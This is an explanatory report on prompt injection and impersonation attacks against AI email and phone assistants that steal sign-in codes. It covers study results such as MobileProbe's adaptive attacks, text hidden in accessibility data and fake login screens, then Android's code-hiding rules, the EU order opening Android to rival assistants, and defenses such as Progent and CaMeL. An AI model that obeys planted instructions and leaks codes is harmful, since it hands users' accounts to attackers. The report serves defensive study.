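Wu and colleagues then tried the billing attack on 63 working email apps, using mailboxes they had set up themselves. With Gmail, they tested each app with all six models, and the attack eventually succeeded against all 378 combinations. This took 696 attempts, so about 54 percent of attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the most resistant model, but the attack still succeeded against it after an average of 2.4 attempts. Results were similar with nine other email providers.

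Most of these apps would let such an attack finish, because 57 of the 63 can act on the mailbox without asking the user. Four popular spam and phishing detectors flagged only 5 to 9 percent of the attack emails, perhaps because developers trained them on messages meant to fool people.

Wu and colleagues found the apps through GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, so the results may not apply to the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their own mail services. There is good evidence that the flaws themselves are real. Of the 67 vendors the researchers notified, 22 acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The vendors had not fixed those flaws when the study came out, and the researchers withheld the details.

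### Impersonation without hidden instructions

In June 2026, Varonis ran phishing tests on an assistant built with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent, and found that impersonation worked without any hidden text.

Impersonation is a different kind of failure from indirect prompt injection, although the result may be the same. The assistant may correctly treat the email as coming from someone other than its user but misidentify the sender. If a colleague really had asked for a code that had just arrived on a shared account, the user might have wanted the assistant to send it.

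Filters that look for planted commands are poorly suited to this problem, because a polite request from a supposed colleague contains nothing unusual. A better check would establish who sent the message and whether that person is allowed to have the information. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* failed to establish who the sender was.

People fall for such requests too, but an assistant that answers mail unsupervised is a more convenient target because it can reply in the few minutes before the code expires, even if its owner is asleep.

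### Phone assistants

Three studies from 2026 tested assistants that read a phone's screen and operate its apps. None used a confirmation code as the attacker's target, and the amount of help the attacker received varied between studies.

Researchers usually plant a test attack on one screen, so an assistant that takes another route through the phone never sees it and is recorded as safe. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that assistants never encountered the attack in 12 to 23 percent of tasks when a human expert chose its location in advance.

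The team's system, MobileProbe, first observes how an assistant carries out a task, then chooses the screen where an attack is most likely to work. It writes several versions of the attack, tries them, and revises the most promising ones, using up to 15 evaluations per task. Jin and colleagues applied it to 83 cases across 12 apps on an emulated Android phone. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model that locates buttons, and GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone.

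| Method of attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with second model | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| An older automated method, with the same budget | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

All three methods used the locations that MobileProbe had chosen, so the differences come from the attacks themselves. Gemini looks about five times as safe as GUI-Owl when the attacks use fixed templates, but it has no advantage against an attacker who adapts.

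The 85 percent figure somewhat overstates the risk to real users. In 39 of the 83 cases, the attack was a false dialog box in a tampered version of an app, which the user would first have had to install. The attack succeeded if the assistant pressed "Accept". In the other 44 cases, the attack was text in ordinary content such as emails and messages, and MobileProbe succeeded 78 to 82 percent of the time. A real attacker usually could not watch a victim's assistant at work, but could test attacks on their own copy.

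*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) examines how text reaches a phone assistant. Android gives screen readers for blind users a structured description of everything on the screen, and many assistants read it because it is cheaper and more reliable than a screenshot. The description can include text that the user can't see. In 420 trials on real phones, the researchers planted instructions in nine places and tested two open-source assistants, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two models. The table gives the results for some of those places.

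| Where the instructions were | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Text invisible to the user | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| All places tested | 82.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of assistant, and an assistant that resisted attacks in one place could still be fooled in another. Mobile-Use with Qwen resisted every attack through notifications and notes but was fooled by four out of five on a web page. The Mobile-Use figures for each place are rough because each comes from only five trials. Giving MobileRun screenshots in addition to the text description reduced the attacks' success rate in some set-ups and slightly raised it in another.

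In eight of the nine places, the planted text was an instruction to leave the task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, which identifies the software version. This is a good test of whether an outsider can redirect an assistant to private information in another app. It is a weaker test of theft, because a trial counted as a success once the number appeared in the assistant's answer or logs, even though it had not reached an attacker.

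In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on five open-source assistants that control a phone from a computer, with 20 trials of each. They assumed that the victim had already installed a malicious app. At least six of the attacks worked on every assistant.

In one test, six models each read text too faint for people to normally see in at least 18 of 20 trials. The text contained no instruction, so the test did not measure whether the models would obey hidden instructions. A more complete attack used a false login screen, which a malicious app displayed when the assistant opened WeChat. Every assistant entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials.

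Another of the attacks could expose a code without misleading the model. Three of the assistants passed some or all of the text they typed through a channel that any installed app could listen to without special permission. In tests with an account number and a name in non-Latin characters, the malicious app captured the sensitive details every time. A code containing only digits would be less exposed, because two of the three assistants used the channel only for unusual characters, though the third, Open-AutoGLM, sent everything through it.

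This last attack is more like the older SMS malware than like prompt injection. The malicious app would not need permission to read texts if the assistant typed the code where the app could receive it. Making the model better at recognizing planted instructions would not help.

### Stronger attackers and newer models

In both the email and phone studies, tailored attacks succeeded roughly ten times as often as standard ones against the stronger models. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks measure whether a model can resist those attacks, which developers can train it on, but an attacker can change a message after seeing it fail.

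The attacker's AI model also affects the result. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. This benchmark simulates an office with email and calendars, a bank, a travel service and the chat service Slack. It checks what the assistant did, such as whether it sent an email, rather than what it says it did. One of the attacker's goals was to make the assistant email an outsider when the user had only asked about a calendar event.

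Hofer and colleagues used an AI model to write attacks and revise them based on the target's responses, with the aim of finding a single attack that would work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, attacks written by GPT-5-mini succeeded only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for attacks written by GPT-5 itself. The target and tasks were the same, so testing only with GPT-5-mini's attacks would have made GPT-5 look nearly twelve times safer.

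The attacks with an average success rate of 4.7 percent worked at least once on 30 percent of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Attacks tailored to each combination had almost the same average rate, 4.5 percent, but worked on only about 14 percent of the combinations, because they succeeded more reliably on those. This is another reason the average alone cannot predict what happens over repeated attempts.

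Hofer and colleagues also tested attacks made of apparently random characters, which a program had refined on a small open model. These succeeded less than 2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks in ordinary language were easier to reuse. In the Gray Swan contest, one basic template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

Attackers that use AI models get better as the models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes tests in which AI models attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon was also used as an attacker, and it was better than weaker models at rewording an injection so that the target did not treat it as suspicious. Models that were better at finding and exploiting software flaws were generally also better at these attacks.

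Newer models resist more of the known attacks. In the Gray Swan rerun, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat, but higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, as planted emails do.

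Models and attacks both change, so a published rate can become outdated within months. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also organized a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software that companies actually use. Its results could be more informative for users than tests of a model alone, because the surrounding software determines which tools the model can use and which actions need permission.

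### What criminals have tried

Criminals have begun writing emails meant for AI assistants as well as for people. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that contained instructions for assistants. Sublime Security, another email security company, reported an invoice-fraud campaign the same month.

These reports are evidence of attempts, and a planted instruction in a phishing email works only if an assistant reads it, follows it and has the necessary access. Unlike a code thief, an invoice fraudster wants a payment and may never need to enter the victim's account. Both companies benefit when customers worry about malicious email, although they are also well placed to see it.

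As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal stealing a user's confirmation code through that user's own assistant. Researchers staged the thefts from Comet, Claude in Chrome and Copilot, and the Instagram hackers used Meta's assistant rather than their victims' own.

One likely reason is that phishing pages and phone calls already work on people who have never used an AI assistant. An attack through an assistant works only if the victim has one with access to the right messages, and the attacker may also need to know which product it is. That reason will weaken as more people connect assistants to their mail, particularly assistants that read and answer it without being asked.

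Such thefts may also have happened without anyone recognizing them. The victim would see an ordinary account takeover, and the service would receive a correct code. To find the cause, an investigator would need the assistant's record of what it read and did, and would have to think to check it.

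## Android's rules on which apps may read codes, and the EU order to open Android to rival assistants

An operating system can keep a code from an app entirely, so that tricking the app won't reveal it. Google has increasingly done this on Android, first with codes in notifications and then with codes in text messages. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, has ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has. Most of the order takes effect by August 2027. Google has appealed, partly on security grounds.

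### How Android hides codes from apps

An Android app needs the user's permission to read notifications. Before Android 15, released in 2024, an app with that permission could read every notification, including those with codes, and many malicious apps sought the permission for this reason. According to Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps*, a system component now checks each notification before other apps receive it. If the component detects a code, it marks the notification as sensitive, and an ordinary app gets only a message that the content is hidden.

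An app needs a second permission to see the code, which Google reserves for apps signed with the system's own certificate and apps in certain roles. Most of those roles are open only to system apps. The exceptions are apps that connect to a smartwatch or smart glasses and the app that provides the home screen. Users can remove the protection by turning off "Enhanced notifications" in the settings, which also removes suggested replies.

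Android delays some texts for apps that have permission to read messages directly rather than through notifications. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, a list of what is new in Android 17, earlier versions already withheld texts in the SMS Retriever format from most apps for three hours. Each of these texts contains a short string that identifies one app, which receives the text immediately. Android 17 extends the delay to a second format, WebOTP.

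The last line of a WebOTP message gives a website's domain name after an @ sign and the code after a # sign, so that a browser can offer to fill in the code on that site and not on a look-alike. Android 17 uses the domain name to decide which app may read the message. An app that has proved its connection to the domain gets the text at once. For three hours, most other apps aren't notified when it arrives and can't find it by searching the phone's messages. The rule applies to every app on Android 17, including those their developers haven't updated.

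The delay works because codes usually expire first. If a secret is valid for *L* hours, an app that has to wait three hours can use it for

max(0, *L* − 3)

hours. That is zero for a ten-minute code, but 165 hours for a link that works for a week. A texted link might not trigger the delay anyway, because the rule covers messages in the two formats. The same goes for a code in an ordinary sentence with neither marker. Liderman (2026), in *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, describes the protection more broadly, as hiding codes in texts from most apps for three hours. Liderman directs Android's security and privacy team, but the technical documentation is the better guide to what the rule covers.

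### Is the default assistant exempt?

The documentation exempts "the default SMS assistant app, connected device companion apps, etc." from the delay. The first item is unclear, because Android lets users choose a default texting app and a default assistant but has no role called "SMS assistant". Google may have left out a comma and meant to exempt both, or it may have meant only the texting app, which has to receive texts and was exempt under the older rule. The list is also incomplete, since it ends in "etc."

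| | Codes in notifications | Codes in text messages |
|---|---|---|
| **How Android recognizes them** | It scans the notification | It looks for one of two message formats |
| **What most apps receive** | A notice that the content is hidden | Nothing for three hours |
| **Third-party apps that are exempt** | Watch and smart-glasses apps, the home screen | The app the code is meant for, the default texting app, apps for connected devices |
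| **The default assistant** | Not exempt if it is a third-party app | Unclear |

The answer is clearer for notifications, because the assistant role is not among the third-party roles that Android Authority lists. A rival assistant that the user installs would therefore not see the codes. Gemini might see them, since Google's software comes preinstalled on most Android phones and could qualify as a system app. A phone maker can also give a built-in assistant system permissions that no downloaded app could get, as happened with the Doubao phone in China.

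iOS avoids most of these complications because it doesn't let third-party apps read texts at all. The system itself finds the code and offers it above the keyboard when the user is signing in. Apple therefore needs neither a delay nor a list of exempt apps, but a third-party assistant on an iPhone also can't help its user with ordinary texts.

### Codes in email and on the screen

Neither company's rules cover codes in a mailbox. Android can hide a code in an email notification, but any assistant with an email connector or a signed-in browser can still read the email. This is a large gap because many websites let anyone with access to the account owner's email reset the password. If a service switches from sending codes by SMS to sending them by email, Android's delay no longer applies to them.

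The other gap is that an app that can read the screen can read a code once the user opens the message. Many phone assistants read the screen through the accessibility service that screen readers use. Android 17 removes that access from every app not labeled as an accessibility tool, but only for users who turn on Advanced Protection, the setting with the strictest safeguards.

Liderman also describes new warnings, aimed at malware, about apps that forward texts to another number or abuse accessibility permissions. An assistant misled by a planted email is harder to recognize, because it normally reads the screen and sends messages.

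### What the Commission ordered

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach customers. One of those duties, in Article 6(7), requires Google to give competitors free access to the Android features that its own services use. The Commission began working out what this means for AI assistants in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July.

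The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives two reasons for the order: about 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and Gemini has almost exclusive access to many of the features that make an assistant useful, such as taking actions in other apps. Google must open these features to rival assistants in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

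Rival assistants' access must be as effective as Gemini's, on phones from every manufacturer. Google can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant or add unnecessary steps for the user. It must also share new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them. Users decide which assistants to install and what each may access.

The decision covers 11 features. The other three concern wake words and AI models that run on the phone, but these eight could affect what happens to a code:

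| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Restricted to certified assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Receive information about what the user is doing when called | No |
| Ambient data | Follow the screen, microphone, camera and speakers in real time | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking at the phone | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use screen contents and location to make suggestions without being asked | Yes |
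| Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks in other apps, including Gmail, Messages and Phone | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |

No feature on the list specifically covers notifications. The April draft listed them as an input for context-aware intelligence, along with contacts and SMS, according to passages Apple (2026) quoted in its response to the Commission's consultation. The Commission's description of the final version gives screen contents and location as examples, so the final list of inputs may be narrower. Either way, an assistant might have to be certified before it could receive notifications through this feature.

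Live access to the screen is less protected because it counts as ambient data, which is not a restricted feature. A rival assistant would need the user's consent but no certificate. If the user opened an email containing a code while the assistant was following the screen, the assistant could read the code. Screen automation is more powerful because it would let the assistant open the email app itself, and Google may demand certification for it. Background execution would let an assistant keep working while its user is asleep, making it more likely to read a code before it expires.

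The order does not necessarily give rival assistants access to texted codes. It requires Google to give rivals the same access as its own services, so Google could keep hiding codes from them if it hid codes from Gemini too. If Gemini were exempt from Android's rules on reading codes, rivals would have a strong argument for the same exemption. Google might not be able to argue that the exemption is only for the default assistant, because the order bars it from making access depend on a default role.

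### Why the counts of features differ

The Commission counts 11 features, but *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a post on legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's competition blog, counts 13 in the April draft and 12 in the final decision. The counts differ because of how the Commission merged two of the draft's features into others.

The final decision has no separate feature for proactive suggestions, such as showing a flight number when a friend asks about it. The draft in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* treated the display of these suggestions separately from the tools a rival would need to build its own. The Commission now describes them under context-aware intelligence. Wolters Kluwer also counts the feature as gone, which is why its count is 12.

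The other was integration with Google's own services. The post says that this feature survives under the name "features for access to resources". In the Commission's list, however, that is the heading for a group of three features that the post already counts separately. Access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps now comes under structured on-device integration. Removing both features gives

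13 − 2 = 11

which matches the Commission's list item by item. An earlier commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, gives a total of nine for the draft. It refers to features "already present" in Android, so it probably groups the measures differently or leaves some out.

### Who certifies an assistant

The Commission's final decision adds a certification scheme, which the April draft lacked. Google can limit the five restricted features to assistants certified as meeting certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google can certify assistants itself or through independent third parties that it approves, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

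Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Assessing each application may take up to four weeks. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant's resilience.

The Wolters Kluwer post objects that these standards are not measurable, which will make it hard for the Commission to tell a justified refusal from an attempt to keep out a competitor. The post also finds the scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple and connected devices, in which the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper could not use its own discretion to decide who benefits from Article 6(7). According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than headphones or watches.

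The lack of a measurable standard is also a security problem. Tests of how often attackers fool an assistant already exist, but the MobileProbe study showed that a model can look safe against fixed attacks and still fail against attacks that adapt. A certificate based on fixed attacks could therefore give false reassurance. It could also go out of date when the developer changes the underlying model, so Google would need to repeat the tests.

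### The dispute over security

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities" and that phone makers play a key role in vetting them. It said the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting.

The Commission replies in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) that the decision contains "robust safeguards". Besides certification, it points to user consent and existing EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The DMA also allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. A Commission official relied on that provision in June when she called the security objections a "non-argument", according to the regulatory news service MLex. But the Commission added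 the certification scheme a month later, which suggests it took at least some of the objections seriously.

The attacks on Gemini undermine part of Google's case. In 2025, SafeBreach manipulated Gemini through ordinary notifications, so Google's control of both the assistant and the operating system had not made Gemini's access to notifications safe.

Google's better argument is that it fixed the flaw on its own servers within three months, while a small company with the same access might respond more slowly. The danger also grows with the number of assistants on a phone, because one malicious text can reach every assistant that reads notifications, and the attacker needs only one of them to obey it. These risks justify examining each developer's security carefully, which certification could do, but not treating every assistant from outside Google as unsafe.

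The Commission relies too much on consent. The user in SafeBreach's demonstrations had consented to Gemini reading notifications, but not to what the attacker did with that access. Certification is a better safeguard, but it applies to third-party assistants and not to Gemini, where researchers had demonstrated the flaw. The Commission does require the conditions to be objective and non-discriminatory. If Google published its tests and Gemini's results, rivals could see whether it was holding them to a stricter standard than itself, and users would learn something about Gemini's safety.

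Apple responded to the draft in May with a more detailed security case. It argued that people can't meaningfully judge permissions that cover the whole phone and interact with one another, and that an assistant tricked by hidden instructions could become a "double agent". It also warned that an app allowed to draw over other apps could put a false login form on top of a banking app.

Apple's evidence included a chart from the Gray Swan contest showing how often attackers fooled each model. They fooled Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, so the chart supports limiting every assistant's access, not just that of Google's competitors. Apple also has a stake in the outcome, because it faces similar duties under the DMA and said it would oppose applying the same measures to iOS.

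Apple proposed instead that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent in the operating system, which would carry them out without handing over raw data. A rival assistant could then ask for a restaurant booking without being able to read the user's messages. This would reduce what a compromised assistant could leak, but the trusted agent would still have to read those messages and could itself be misled. On Android, the agent would presumably also belong to Google, so rivals would depend on a competitor for everything their assistants did on the phone.

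Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed the decision. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. An appeal to that court does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google must still publish its draft certification terms by February unless the court orders otherwise.

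## Permission systems that limit what an assistant can read and send

Certification determines which assistants may use a phone's features, but it does not limit what a certified assistant can do after a planted email misleads it. Several research groups have proposed permission systems that would set such limits. These systems run as ordinary software outside the language model and check what the assistant tries to read or send against fixed rules, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past them. The permissions users grant today are much coarser.

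### What a Gmail permission covers

An app that connects to Gmail asks the user for permissions from a fixed list. These are the ones on Google's list that matter most for an assistant:

| Permission | What the app can do | Can it see a code? |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | View labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Only in a subject line |
| Read-only | View all messages and settings | Yes |
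| Send | Send email as the user | No, but it can send one out |
| Modify | Read, write and send email, but not delete it permanently | Yes |
| Full access | All of this, and permanent deletion | Yes |

No permission on the list depends on what a message contains, so a user cannot let an assistant read everything except messages with codes. Nor can the user limit which people the assistant sends mail to. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, observe that permission to send mail does not specify which mail the assistant may send. The metadata permission comes closest to protecting codes, but it includes subject lines, where ERNW found its Booking.com code, and it does not let the assistant read the booking itself.

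A company could filter codes out of Gmail data before the model receives it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes software that edits data in this way. Such software can establish that it removed a whole field, such as the body of a message, but masking patterns in free text is only "best effort". A filter would miss some codes and hide some numbers the user needs, because a six-digit code can look like an order number or a door code.

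Many current assistants rely mostly on the model to limit what they read and send. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar assistants, two of them designed with security in mind. All four put the user's instructions and untrusted text into the same context.

### One request and three emails

Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward a hotel booking to Ana, a friend in the user's contacts. The inbox contains the hotel's confirmation, a sign-in code from the user's bank and an email from an attacker. The attacker's email mentions a hotel booking so that the assistant's search will find it, and includes instructions to send the bank code to the attacker.

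With an ordinary connector, the assistant searches the mailbox and reads both the confirmation and the attacker's email. If the planted instructions work, it finds the bank code and sends it to the attacker. Gmail's read and send permissions allow all these steps, so only the model's training and the vendor's filters can prevent the theft.

### Permissions for a single task

A task-scoped permission covers only the data and actions that one task needs and ends with that task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, build such permissions from rules about which tools an assistant may use and what values it may give them. A rule can allow email to Ana, for example, and to nobody else. For the hotel booking, Progent could work like this:

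1. **Write the first rules.** A language model reads the user's request, before anyone else's text can influence it. Its rules allow the assistant to look up Ana and search for the booking.
2. **Add Ana's address.** The assistant finds the address in the user's contacts. The rules now allow email to that address only.
3. **Read the search results.** The assistant reads the confirmation and the attacker's email.
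4. **Block the theft.** If the attacker's email misleads the assistant, it tries to open the bank's message. No rule allows this, so Progent refuses. It would also refuse an email to the attacker.
5. **Finish the task.** The assistant sends the booking to Ana.

The rules have to change as the assistant learns more, and the model that updates them also reads untrusted text. Progent therefore has a separate program compare the old and new rules. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of actions that rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

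*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Anything wider needs approval, including step 2 if the first rules did not allow any email. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of updates were of this type.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent when every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5 percent with the initial rules and no updates, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and each expansion. The assistant completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

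The narrower the rules for reading, the better this protects a code. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues always allowed read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive. A system meant to protect codes should not include mailbox search among those tools. Models also make mistakes when they decide what a task requires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted unnecessary ones.

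Progent does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The attacker could disguise the email as the hotel's confirmation and include a link to a fake payment page. The assistant might then forward it to Ana, which the rules allow, and she would receive it from someone she trusts.

### Choosing among the permissions a service offers

Progent sits between the assistant and its tools, so it can define its own rules. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer. It works out which permissions include others, selects a minimal set for the assistant's plan and asks the user to approve it.

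MiniScope would do little to protect the user who asked the assistant to forward the hotel booking. Forwarding requires permission to read and send mail, and Gmail's read and send permissions cover the whole mailbox and every recipient. MiniScope would withhold permission to delete mail, but the assistant could still send the bank code to the attacker. It would help more if the user had asked only for a summary, because the assistant would then have no permission to send.

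The smallest set of permissions isn't always well defined either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analyzes the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2 percent of tasks built from Google's table and about 30 percent of those built from Microsoft's, there were two or more minimal sets, each allowing something the others did not. To list a user's Google Analytics accounts, for example, an app can ask for a read-only permission that covers 73 operations in three services, or for an editing permission that covers 148 in two. The first can't change anything but reaches more services. MiniScope chooses between such sets with a cost formula, but Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

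Some designs tie permission to the details of an action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which would authorize an assistant to send a specific booking to Ana, for example, whereas Gmail's permission covers sending email in general. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every ordinary task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that everyday requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

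### Permissions that expire

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose an assistant that starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan draws on a budget that gradually refills. Borrowing costs more as the assistant approaches a forbidden combination of powers, according to the multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

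where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The combination in their example is untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change something. A mailbox supplies the first two, so *φ* = 2/3 and *s* = 3.

In the paper's illustrative figures, read access uses 1 unit a minute before the multiplier, and the budget refills at 5 units a minute. With the multiplier, reading a mailbox would use about 3 units a minute, which is less than the refill rate, so an assistant could do it all day. The budget would limit an attacker who needed to open many repositories or folders, but an attacker needs only one read to get a code.

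Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so they also ban the full combination regardless of the budget. In the hotel example, the ban would stop the assistant from emailing the code to the attacker. It would also stop the assistant from emailing the booking to Ana, unless the user approved an exception. The proposal comes with a short simulation but no tests on real assistants.

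### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking can tell Ana's address from the attacker's by recording where each one came from. SOPGuard did this for websites, but it relied on a language model to work out the sources. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, ordinary software keeps the record. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which extends his own 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. With the hotel booking, the steps would be:

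1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model sees the user's request and none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: look up Ana's address, search for the booking, pick out the right message and send it to Ana.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program line by line and operates the mail and contacts tools.
3. **Extract.** A second, "quarantined" model reads the emails that the search found. It has no tools and can only return an answer in a set format, here the number of the message that contains the booking.
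4. **Label.** The interpreter tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the tags. Ana's address comes from the user's contacts, while the message number comes from mail that strangers can write.
5. **Check.** Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The policy might allow email to trusted addresses and have the user approve any other. Ana's address passes, and the interpreter sends the booking.

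The planted instructions reach only the quarantined model, which cannot open the bank's message or send anything. The program has no step that looks for a confirmation code, and text in an email cannot add such a step.

The tags matter most when an address comes from untrusted text. In the example Willison discusses, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can influence the notes could get the quarantined model to return a different address. With two models and no tags, the assistant would send the document to that address. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so it can ask the user before sending it.

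The attacker might still influence which message goes to Ana. If the bank's email were among the search results, the quarantined model could return that email's number, and a policy that checked only the recipient would let the email through. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports this kind of failure in another system, where a rule that checked only the destination could authorize a message containing a secret.

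A stricter rule can specify the exact content, but a small error can then block legitimate actions. In the same study, one such rule stopped both attacks but also both legitimate uploads. The uploads failed because the text contained the symbols for a line break instead of an actual line break. After a correction, the uploads went through and the attacks still failed.

### What CaMeL's security costs

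*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation of CaMeL. In one, a document directed a payment, a type of attack that CaMeL's developers had excluded from those it was meant to stop. In the other, the assistant only quoted hotel reviews word for word, but AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the answer contained the attacker's words. Both attacks concern the content of documents, and CaMeL controls where data may go but can't determine whether an invoice or a review is honest.

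When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its policies on, every attack failed, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. Separating the two models is therefore not enough protection by itself, and users cannot turn off the policies to get more done without exposing themselves to attack.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL and Progent with a newer system, SecureClaw, on the same AgentDojo tasks:

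| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed during attacks (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 (31.0%) | 29 (29.9%) |
| Progent | At least 20 | 337 (53.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |
| SecureClaw | 20 fewer than Progent | 356 (56.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |

SecureClaw's developers ran the two older systems through adapters and had an interest in a favorable comparison. Progent also did worse in this comparison than in its own tests, where 1 percent of attacks succeeded. But CaMeL's low completion rate is consistent with other results. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested a different data-flow system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA completed about 15 percent more tasks than CaMeL when both ran without policies, and about twice as many when both enforced them. Enforcing policies therefore reduced CaMeL's completion rate far more than ELBA's,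 which suggests that data-flow tracking doesn't have to be as restrictive as it is in CaMeL.

CaMeL has difficulties partly because it plans before it reads. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. Developers must therefore describe the format of every output in advance, a modest job done once for each set of tools. A request such as "do what Alice asks in her email" is harder, because the plan depends on text that the privileged model must not see. Progent can handle this request by expanding its rules with the user's approval, but the user then has to judge whether each expansion came from Alice or from an attacker.

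Labels can also spread until they block useful work. If an assistant combines a private message with a public report, the result inherits the message's restrictions, and so does anything based on that result. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in systems of different sizes and layouts. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not eliminate it. Someone has to decide when a label can safely be removed, such as when a summary contains nothing private.

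CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking them through. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defense that does not add more AI, and hopes well-chosen default policies will make it practical.

### The Rule of Two and other limits on combinations

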